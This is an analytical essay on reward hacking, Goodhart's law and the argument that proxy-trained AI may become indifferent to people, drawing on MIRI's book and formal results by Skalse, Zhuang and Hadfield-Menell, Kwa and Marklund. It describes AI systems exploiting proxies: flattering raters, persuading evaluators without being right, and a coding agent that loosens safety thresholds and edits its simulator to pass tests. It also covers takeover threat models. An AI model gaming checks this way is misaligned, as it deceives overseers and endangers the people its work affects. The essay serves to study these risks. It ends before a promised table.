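# Training AI on proxies for human values, and whether it produces indifference to people

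## The argument and the terms it needs

Developers train AI systems on signals they can measure, such as a game score, a person's rating or an automatic test result. These signals only approximate what the developers want. A long-standing argument in AI safety is that this approximation becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. According to this argument, such training produces systems with goals that do not involve people, and a powerful enough system would destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing them. The best-known statement of the argument is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Critics accept some steps of the argument and reject others.

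*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, gives a simple example of the argument's starting point. OpenAI was training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim closely enough. Their program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way up the track. It did not finish the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

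The boat had not malfunctioned. A boat that races passes each target and reaches the end, while a boat in the lagoon collects three more targets on every circuit. Google DeepMind (2020) discussed the same boat and attributed the problem to rewards for intermediate steps, which can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, each position s has a value Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. When γ is 1, a boat that returns to its starting point earns zero for the loop because the gains and losses cancel. The points for targets don't cancel, so the boat could keep raising its score by circling.

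Three terms describe what happened. The *intended goal* is what the people training a system want from it, whether or not they can state it; here, it was winning the race. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in, here the score. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy while failing the intended goal. Clark and Amodei thought the problem was general, because people often cannot capture exactly what they want and instead use "imperfect but easily measured proxies". They also wrote that using such proxies often works well, and that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. Human feedback, which is also a proxy, has since become a standard part of training language models.

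### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the training into two main stages. The first is *pretraining*, in which a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, processes a vast body of mostly human text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the way it began, so it will write a recipe if given the start of one, and probably a threat too.

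The second stage turns this into something people can use. Much of it is *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. The reward comes from one of two sources.

One is human judgement. In the usual set-up, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. No company can afford a human verdict on every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a number r, and the standard formula turns two such numbers into a prediction:

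P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean raters are equally likely to prefer either answer. A lead of one point means raters will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with a higher r. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model moves far from where it started, which limits how hard they push it towards a higher r. *Optimisation pressure* is this push, whether it comes from more training, more search among possible answers or a more able system.

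The formula has no term for truth or for the rater's welfare. The number r tracks what a rater would choose, and raters, who have limited time and knowledge, choose what looks right to them. The reward model can mispredict those choices, and even a model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes about the answer. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) lists flattery and style over substance among the predictable results, and argues that the method fails entirely once people can no longer follow the solutions they are supposed to judge.

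The other source of reward is an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, software compares the model's final answer with the known one; for a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Flattery doesn't affect the result, but tests cover only some cases. If the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the check uses ten lists, a program that only stores the ten sorted results will pass but fail on other lists. A check on a final number also gives full marks to a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. When software can verify every line of a proof, the only remaining question is whether the formal statement matches what people meant.

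So human ratings and automatic checks both differ from the intended goal, but in different ways. People can rate almost anything a user might ask for, but they make mistakes. Automatic checks aren't affected by fatigue or charm, but they exist only for tasks where somebody can write the check, and nobody has written one for whether the AI leaves the user better off.

### What indifference means

*Indifference* means giving no weight to what happens to people for its own sake. An indifferent system has no preference between two outcomes that are identical in everything it steers towards and differ only in how people fare. It may still treat people well for a long time if they control its power supply or grade its answers, because their approval is then useful to it, so good behaviour under supervision does not show whether a system is indifferent.

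Unlike an indifferent system, a malicious one would give weight to what happens to people, counting harm to them as a gain. The argument does not require malice. MIRI compares the AI to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates them. *The Problem* says the fatal outcome requires no "malice, resentment, or misunderstanding", only something that far surpasses people in intelligence and is as indifferent to them as builders are to the crabgrass on a construction site.

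The argument also does not concern obedience to bad orders. When a criminal has an AI system write malicious software, the system is doing what its user wants, and the remedy is to control the user or refuse the request. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares set this case aside because their argument does not require the people making the requests to be evil or foolish.

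Incompetence is harder to separate from indifference, because early illustrations of the argument blurred the two. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sketched a much-repeated scenario in the *New Yorker* in which a machine ordered to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore objected in 2014 that a machine so bad at reading instructions would have failed far simpler tests, such as putting a red block on a green one, long before anyone gave it power. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated facts and faulty code as reliability problems and treats loss of control under its own heading.

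Loosemore's objection to that scenario is a good one, but it doesn't address indifference. A system can know what people meant and still not act on it, just as a salesman may understand a customer's interests without serving them. Greater ability should cure misunderstanding, but it doesn't by itself cure indifference, and it increases the harm an indifferent system could do.

### How the claim developed

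In the sentence most people quote, from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people and simply has other uses for their atoms. At that time, people usually pictured programmers writing a goal into a machine and getting it slightly wrong.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, worked through many such goals. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala (2015) complained that the paper had conflated two claims. The first, which Sotala called the Indifference Thesis, says that an AI can harm people without being hostile to them if it gives no weight to some of what they value. Sotala thought most people would grant this, given how people treat ants when building a road over their nests. The second, the Difficulty Thesis, says that getting an AI to care about human values in the right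 way is so hard that even careful and determined builders may fail. Sotala thought the real disagreement was about this second thesis, and judged that the paper had argued reasonably well for the first but had not supported the second at all. Sotala had once argued for a strong form of the Difficulty Thesis but was now willing to defend only a weak one, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

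The Indifference Thesis, as Sotala words it, is also milder than later claims. It covers *some* of the things people care about, so a system could be indifferent to the beauty of coastlines and still value people's survival and freedom. To conclude that extinction would follow, the argument has to show that the indifference extends to people's survival, or that small gaps between the system's values and human values grow into large ones.

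By 2016, Yudkowsky had set out the argument as a numbered list of statements and challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny them. The first, which Caplan (2016) quotes, is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a machine can apply intelligence to any compact goal, so being clever does not make it kind. The second is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as resources, so an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has a use for the matter in human bodies. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge. Soares later considered the objection that an AI with no interest in people might leave them alone, and responded in *But why would the AI kill us* by pointing to the energy stored in living things.

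By 2025 the account of where the bad goal comes from had changed. Training adjusts a modern language model's numbers until its behaviour scores well, and whatever the model then steers towards comes from that process, not from goals someone wrote in. MIRI therefore plays down the old fable about the careless wish, arguing that developers are nowhere near being able to give a very powerful AI a wish at all. According to the online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers why an AI trained to be helpful would turn out to want the wrong things. The book relies on a comparison with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced creatures with a taste for sugar. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in forcefully.

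People outside MIRI share this concern. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that getting answers people like is different from making sure a system pursues the goals they intended (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training on human ratings while at OpenAI, also spoke there, and both described the method as a temporary "band-aid". However, the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes dissenting replies to the book by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill and by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

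### The five premises

The argument from proxies to catastrophe has five premises.

1. **The training signal is a proxy.** Ratings, tests and reward models measure something near the intended goal. (Board games are an exception. Winning is all that anyone asks of a chess program, and the rules define it exactly.)
2. **Stronger optimisation widens the gap between the proxy and the intended goal.** This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target.
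3. **The system's learned goals are not the intended ones either.** A *learned goal* is what a trained system in fact steers towards, and it may match neither the proxy nor the intended goal.
4. **A capable system pursues its learned goals over long periods and in situations unlike its training.**
5. **Goals that leave people out, backed by enough power, end badly for people.** Some versions add value fragility, the claim that even slightly wrong values, optimised to the extreme, give a world worth almost nothing to people.

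Premises 1 and 2 amount to the claim that systems exploit proxies. Premise 3 is the claim that training produces unintended goals, and premises 4 and 5 together amount to the claim that those goals would be fatal. The boat example is a little evidence for the first claim. Someone can accept that claim and reject the other two without contradiction.

Critics of the book tend to dispute premise 3 or a later one. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith reconstructs the book's reasoning in three steps: current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training; the world such AIs most want has no value to people; and a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could take over and create that world. Carlsmith is unsure of the first step, partly because pretraining gives a model human concepts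 such as honesty very early. Carlsmith grants the second step for AIs that care about long-term outcomes and optimise for them extremely hard. The main objection is that nobody needs to build an AI like that. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue could have rather odd motives and still be safe, so Carlsmith doubts premise 4 most.

Premise 2 is about the training signal and premise 3 is about the system that training produces, but writers often offer evidence for one as though it supported the other. MIRI calls the corresponding tasks *outer alignment*, choosing the right goal to train for, and *inner alignment*, getting any particular goal into the system at all, and regards the inner task as more fundamental. Either can fail without the other. In the boat example, the signal was at fault because the score rewarded circling, and the agent circled. The *International AI Safety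 Report 2026* describes the reverse case, in which an agent was correctly rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The difference also affects which remedies would work. Better tests and more careful raters repair the signal, but if premise 3 holds, a system trained on a flawless signal could still end up with the wrong goals. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

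Flattery shows how hard it can be to tell which premise a piece of evidence supports. Chatbots that learned from ratings often flatter their users, and the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this both as a bare impulse to flatter, like a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts, and as a habit of doing whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button. These are different learned goals. A system that steers towards the thumbs-up would stop flattering a user who plainly disliked it, whereas a system with the bare impulse would carry on. If flattery always earned approval in training, the training data fit both descriptions equally well, and counting flattering answers will not show which is right. Somebody has to test whether the system still flatters when flattery loses approval.

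## When pursuing a proxy lowers the true goal

When flattery earns approval, there is a gap between the proxy and the intended goal. Premise 2 is that such gaps widen as developers optimise the proxy harder, and it is usually supported by Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither version includes a mechanism, which matters because some kinds of error in a proxy only reduce the benefit of optimising it, while others turn the benefit into a loss.

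*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which pursuing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking high scorers partly selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but they won't be the best players available. A coach who knows how weakly height correlates with skill can allow for this by expecting less of a very tall recruit.

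In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits, so the same reading then accompanies far more damage than it did in ordinary wind. This problem would not show up in readings from ordinary days.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy by changing something that doesn't affect the goal. Good answers are often long, because informative answers take more words, so a reward model may learn to favour length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that optimising against such a model yields longer answers of no higher quality.

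*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

Any inexact proxy has some regressional error, which does no harm by itself, because the tall recruits are still better than recruits chosen at random. The other three mechanisms can make further optimisation counterproductive. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a proxy that looks informative but gives the worst option the highest score. A language model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) to a question 49 per cent of the time, a fair one (0.6) another 49 per cent, and a poor one (0.4) 2 per cent. The reward model mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the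 poor answer, so the good answer scores 0.62, the fair one 0.48 and the poor one 0.64. In everyday use the score is a decent guide, because it ranks good above fair and the poor answer is rare.

If the system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average quality rises at first. With four draws it goes from 0.74 to 0.84, because most of the fair answers drop out. With more draws, the poor answer turns up more often, and the system picks it whenever it appears because it scores highest. From 19 draws onwards, average quality is lower than with a single draw, and as the number of draws keeps growing, the chance of getting the poor answer approaches 100%. The reward model stays the same throughout, so the decline comes only from drawing more answers.

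### Whether any proxy is safe at every pressure

A developer might hope to find a proxy that can't go wrong in this way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned that hope into a definition. Let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions, and let J(π) be the total reward it can expect. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

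J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more to the owner than a room the proxy rewards.

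That safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If it can also clean a room with some probability, it could clean the attic 10 per cent more often and the kitchen 50 per cent less often, which raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.4. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the available policies include all such mixtures, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and trivial ones that rank all policies equally. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy does each thing. When two sets of weights differ in more than scale, some small shift in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs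 from the true reward always exists.

The theorem addresses only whether a harmful change exists, and training may never find it. The definition of hackability also includes harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that would score badly on dishes while solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

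### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, looked for conditions under which pursuing a proxy is certain to lower the true goal. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A robot receives a proxy that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

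Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final. The proof requires only that the omitted attributes use resources that could raise the proxy score elsewhere, so indifference to those attributes is enough to produce this result.

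Gains elsewhere might make up for reaching the floor, and a small example shows when they do. Suppose a scheduling assistant divides 12 hours of someone's day among work, exercise, friends and rest. True utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each, so going from one hour of an activity to two adds as much utility as going from two to four. The proxy adds up the logarithms for work and exercise only.

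| Work, exercise, friends, rest (hours) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.55 | −1.06 |

The proxy score rises at every step. Pursuing the proxy also improves the day at first, because this person was short of work and exercise. After the even split, each extra hour of work is worth less than the hour of rest it replaces. At 4, 4, 2, 2 the day is exactly as good as it was at the start, and from there it gets worse, until friends and rest get six minutes each in the last row.

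Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which true utility must end up low. One is that any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The example meets this condition because of its logarithms, which mean that no amount of work makes up for rest shrinking to zero. If every hour counted equally however the person spent it, each full schedule would be worth 12 and the assistant could not do any harm.

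The theorem also requires the minimum level of some unmentioned attribute to be low enough. If the person refuses to go below 2.5 hours each for friends and rest, the assistant stops at 2.5 hours for each of those and 3.5 hours for each of the other two activities. The true utility is then 4.34, which is higher than on the starting day. The final day is worse than the first only if that minimum is under two hours.

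Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the compactness condition. An attribute's sensitivity, meaning the utility gained by putting one more unit of resource into it, must fall towards zero as the attribute grows. Much of what people value behaves roughly like this. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the proxy included, utility rose at first and later fell below its starting level.

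The theorem relies heavily on the proxy giving the missing attributes no weight. Suppose the assistant gives friends and rest a tenth of their proper weight. It then stops at about 5.45, 5.45, 0.55, 0.55, with a true utility of 2.18. This is a bad outcome, but the loss is limited however hard the assistant optimises. At half the proper weight, it ends at 4, 4, 2, 2, which is no worse than the start. Human raters respond to many things they wouldn't think to list, so a reward model trained on their choices probably gives some weight to most of them, but it gives none to effects the raters never see, such as how the user is doing a month later.

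### Errors at the extremes

A proxy can cover everything people value and still contain errors. The simplest model of this is

proxy = goal + error

and the question is what goal value to expect behind a very high score. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. Human heights have light tails, and nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Fortunes have heavy tails, and some people are thousands of times richer than average.

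Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, which has light tails. Because they have the same variance, each accounts for half of any proxy score on average, so a score of m implies an expected goal value of m/2. Raising the score therefore always raises the expected goal, but by half as much. For example, when the score rises from 2 to 4, the expected goal rises from 1 to 2.

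When a proxy score is the sum of the true goal value and an independent error with much heavier tails, an extremely high score is almost always due to the error. The highest scorers then have a huge error and an ordinary goal value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that under these conditions the expected goal value returns to its average. The gain from optimising disappears, but the expected result is no worse than if nobody had optimised.

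Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, gave names to the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Expected goal as the proxy score rises | A case in which it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks to zero | Goal and error both normal, with the goal varying more |
| Weak | Stays short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, independent exponential error |
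| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is lowest |

An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), uses "strong" in a milder sense, to mean a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. It studies a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and a proxy whose independent error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection on the proxy tightens, the expected goal first rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the level it would have with no selection.

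The drop occurs because, when errors follow a power law, a candidate that needs a larger error to reach the threshold tends to overshoot it by more. If the threshold is 10 and the density falls with the fourth power of the error, a passing candidate with a goal value of 0 has an expected score of 15, while one with a goal value of 1 has an expected score of 14.5. Among candidates that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can backfire even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

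Heavy tails can also help the optimiser. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the highest proxy scores come from cases that are also exceptional on the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law model, the correlation between proxy and goal then approaches 1 among the highest proxy scores.

All these cases assume that the error is independent of the goal. Without independence, pursuing the proxy can lower the goal, not just fail to raise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected goal falls without limit as the proxy rises. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, so checking its average and variance would not reveal the problem. But the error's tail is thicker where the goal is worse, so selecting for extreme scores selects for terrible outcomes. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal has a minimum of zero and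 an average of 1. With one choice of settings, keeping only the cases that score above 20 leaves an expected goal of about 0.0025. Oddly, making the error's tail lighter in that model makes the goal fall faster.

Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normally distributed and the proxy has an error only for mediocre outputs, those with goal values between −1 and 1. The error is also normally distributed, with mean zero. Although the proxy measures excellent outputs perfectly, extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and the expected goal value falls back to zero. Even when the goal and the error are jointly normal, dependence between them can make higher proxy scores predict lower goal values. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5,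 a proxy score of 4 predicts a goal value of −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by requiring the goal to vary more than the error.

When developers train a language model on ratings, they subtract a penalty from its reward if it drifts far from where it began. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a model that produces an answer scoring a million points once in every 100,000 replies gains ten points on average, but incurs almost no penalty because its behavior barely changes. If the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of true quality, however, relaxing the penalty keeps raising true quality.

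Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applied in practice. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous and the search covered only a tiny part of what a model could write. By their theorem, overoptimisation should not occur if the tails are light and the reward model's errors are independent of true quality. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimising hard for the scores of small reward models lowered quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors are not independent of quality, and outputs that exploit them also tend to be bad.

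### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

People may introduce this dependent kind of error when they reward a step towards what they want as though it had value in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example where this does great damage. An agent moves between three states, which we can call a waiting room, a chore and a prize. The agent earns nothing in the waiting room, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It loses one point for each step in the chore, where it may stay or move on to the prize. The prize earns it M points and returns it to the waiting room.

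Let ε be 1 in 100 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on averages 0.97 points per step, which is the best possible. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the chore, where it gives 5 points because the chore leads to the prize. An agent that stays at the chore forever collects 5 proxy points per step, while one that keeps going round collects about 1.03. Staying therefore scores higher on the proxy, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Unlike with the potential-based rewards described earlier, the agent gets the bonus again on every step it stays, much as the boat kept scoring from its targets.

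Marklund and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let r be the true reward and V the value of a state, meaning the future reward it leads to under the best policy. A proxy conflates the two if, up to scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above zero. However small β is, an agent that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible true reward, provided that M is large enough and ε small enough. "Slight" therefore has a particular meaning here, because the smaller the mixing, the more extreme the environment has to be. With the numbers above, a bonus of less than about 0.99 points at the chore would do no harm.

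Learning from human choices can produce this mixture without anyone intending it. Someone may dislike vegetables but choose them over ice cream for their health. A standard method of learning rewards treats that choice as evidence that they enjoy eating vegetables more. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people compare single steps by where those steps lead, the method learns V (long-term value) instead of r (immediate reward).

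In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learned its reward from transcripts of professional sessions. Helping a patient resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards recovery, but a cured patient stops coming, so the highest-scoring treatment might be to repeat one-minute exercises forever.

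The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever a poor but promising state can recur often and the thing people want can't. They leave a general proof to later work and think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

### What limits the loss

None of these theorems shows that every proxy is harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training and finds that some help. A bad answer that outscores the best one can lead to reward hacking, whereas a bad answer with a middling score may only slow training down. The harm also depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a capable enough optimiser causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries a vast amount of information, but a sufficiently constrained optimiser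 can improve on the present.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising a proxy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David argue that the conditions for a good outcome are narrow and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They conclude that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They are right about the difficulty of finding the turning point. In the three-answer example, it depends on an answer that appears 2 per cent of the time, which a tester who read 20 answers would probably miss. But ignorance about which case applies is not evidence for the worst case, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, though limited to two fairly small reward models, provide some evidence of light tails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists finding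 the conditions under which optimising a proxy stays safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

These models also fall far short of showing that pursuing a proxy would lead to human extinction. Utility can fall without limit in them because their assumptions allow it, and nothing in the mathematics equates an attribute the proxy omits with people's survival. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that existing papers on Goodhart's law don't directly address which models would be informative about harm on that scale.

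Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within their model. One is to limit side effects. If the robot must leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in true utility. In the scheduling example, however, with friends and rest fixed at four hours each, work and exercise already split the remaining four hours in the best way, so the assistant cannot improve the schedule. The remedy also requires the designer to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising change to the world as a whole, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do reliably.

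The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At 2, 2, 4, 4, an extra hour is worth most if spent on work or exercise, so a proxy that counts only those two works for now. Once the schedule reaches 3, 3, 3, 3, the person should replace the proxy or switch the assistant off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that small enough steps of this kind raise true utility, as long as the assistant wastes nothing. If it might destroy a lot of one thing for a tiny gain in another, the safest choice is never to switch it on.

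Combining the remedies works better still. The person names one attribute they have too little of and one they have too much of, and the robot trades some of the second for more of the first, leaving the others unchanged. In the example, it could move an hour from friends to work, giving 3, 2, 3, 4, and then an hour from rest to exercise, giving the ideal 3, 3, 3, 3. Under the model's assumptions, repeating such trades always leads to the best achievable state.

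For this to work, people must be able to see what is happening to everything they value, including whatever the current proxy leaves out. The robot must not change the world faster than they can respond, and it must let them replace the proxy or switch the robot off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in their model that the robot always accepts a new proxy.

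## How much information a safe objective would need

The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose depend on people changing the proxy while the robot works. Developers more often fix the objective before training a system to pursue it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy work out how much information about the designer's wishes a fixed proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

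### The model and its two baselines

In the model, an outcome is a full record of what happens once the agent starts work. The designer's true reward, r*, gives each outcome a value. The designer can't write r* down, so the agent receives a proxy, r̂. The agent knows how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. Such a proxy is a *consequentialist objective* because it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

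The paper's example is a coding agent that works on power-grid software and earns reward for reducing outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the simulation tests. These changes reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who noticed these two tricks could penalise them, but couldn't list every other trick in advance.

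Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the value of acting without knowing what the available plans will lead to or which outcomes are good, and the second is the value of optimising an arbitrary reward with full skill. Someone who types random commands into a power grid's computer will mostly get error messages, and the lights will stay on. An expert who runs the grid to maximise the reading on one randomly chosen sensor will probably wreck it. They assume that the first baseline is higher than the second, and place their safety threshold, V†, between the two. This assumption seems reasonable where uninformed actions usually change little, but it would fail in a control room where any button can do damage.

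### The bound

Theorem 1 says that if the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ d(V† ‖ b) / p

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits of information the proxy gives about the true reward. If the designer conveys all this information in a fixed-length message, the message must be at least that many bits long.

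The p on the right is *attainability*. For any one outcome, take the best chance a fully informed agent would have of bringing it about, and average that over the environments the agent might face. The theorem uses the figure for the most attainable outcome. The baseline term b is the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. The function d is a divergence, which measures how much information it takes to raise a success rate from b to a:

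d(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The paper explains the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The outcomes are randomly sorted into 1/p groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. For example, someone with severe allergies might write a ranked list of dishes for a friend, who will go to one of ten restaurants and order the highest-ranked dish on the menu. Each dish is on exactly one menu, and only one dish in a thousand is safe. The writer doesn't know which restaurant the friend will visit, so the top-ranked dish from every menu has to be safe. Identifying a safe dish takes about 10 bits, so ten menus take about 100. If the writer will accept even odds of a safe meal, d is about 4 bits per menu, or 40 in all. The list needs more information as each outcome becomes less likely to be available, because it has to cover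 more possibilities.

### Half a gigabyte or a billion terabytes

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the proxy must contain about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A neural network could easily store that much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-family models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, half a gigabyte would fit into a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

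Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy arrive at a far larger total. For the coding agent, an outcome includes every future prompt, data file and test log, and they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. The table shows what this requires in the toy case, where the baseline term is the share of outcomes that are safe. The threshold is 0.5 and attainability is one in a billion throughout.

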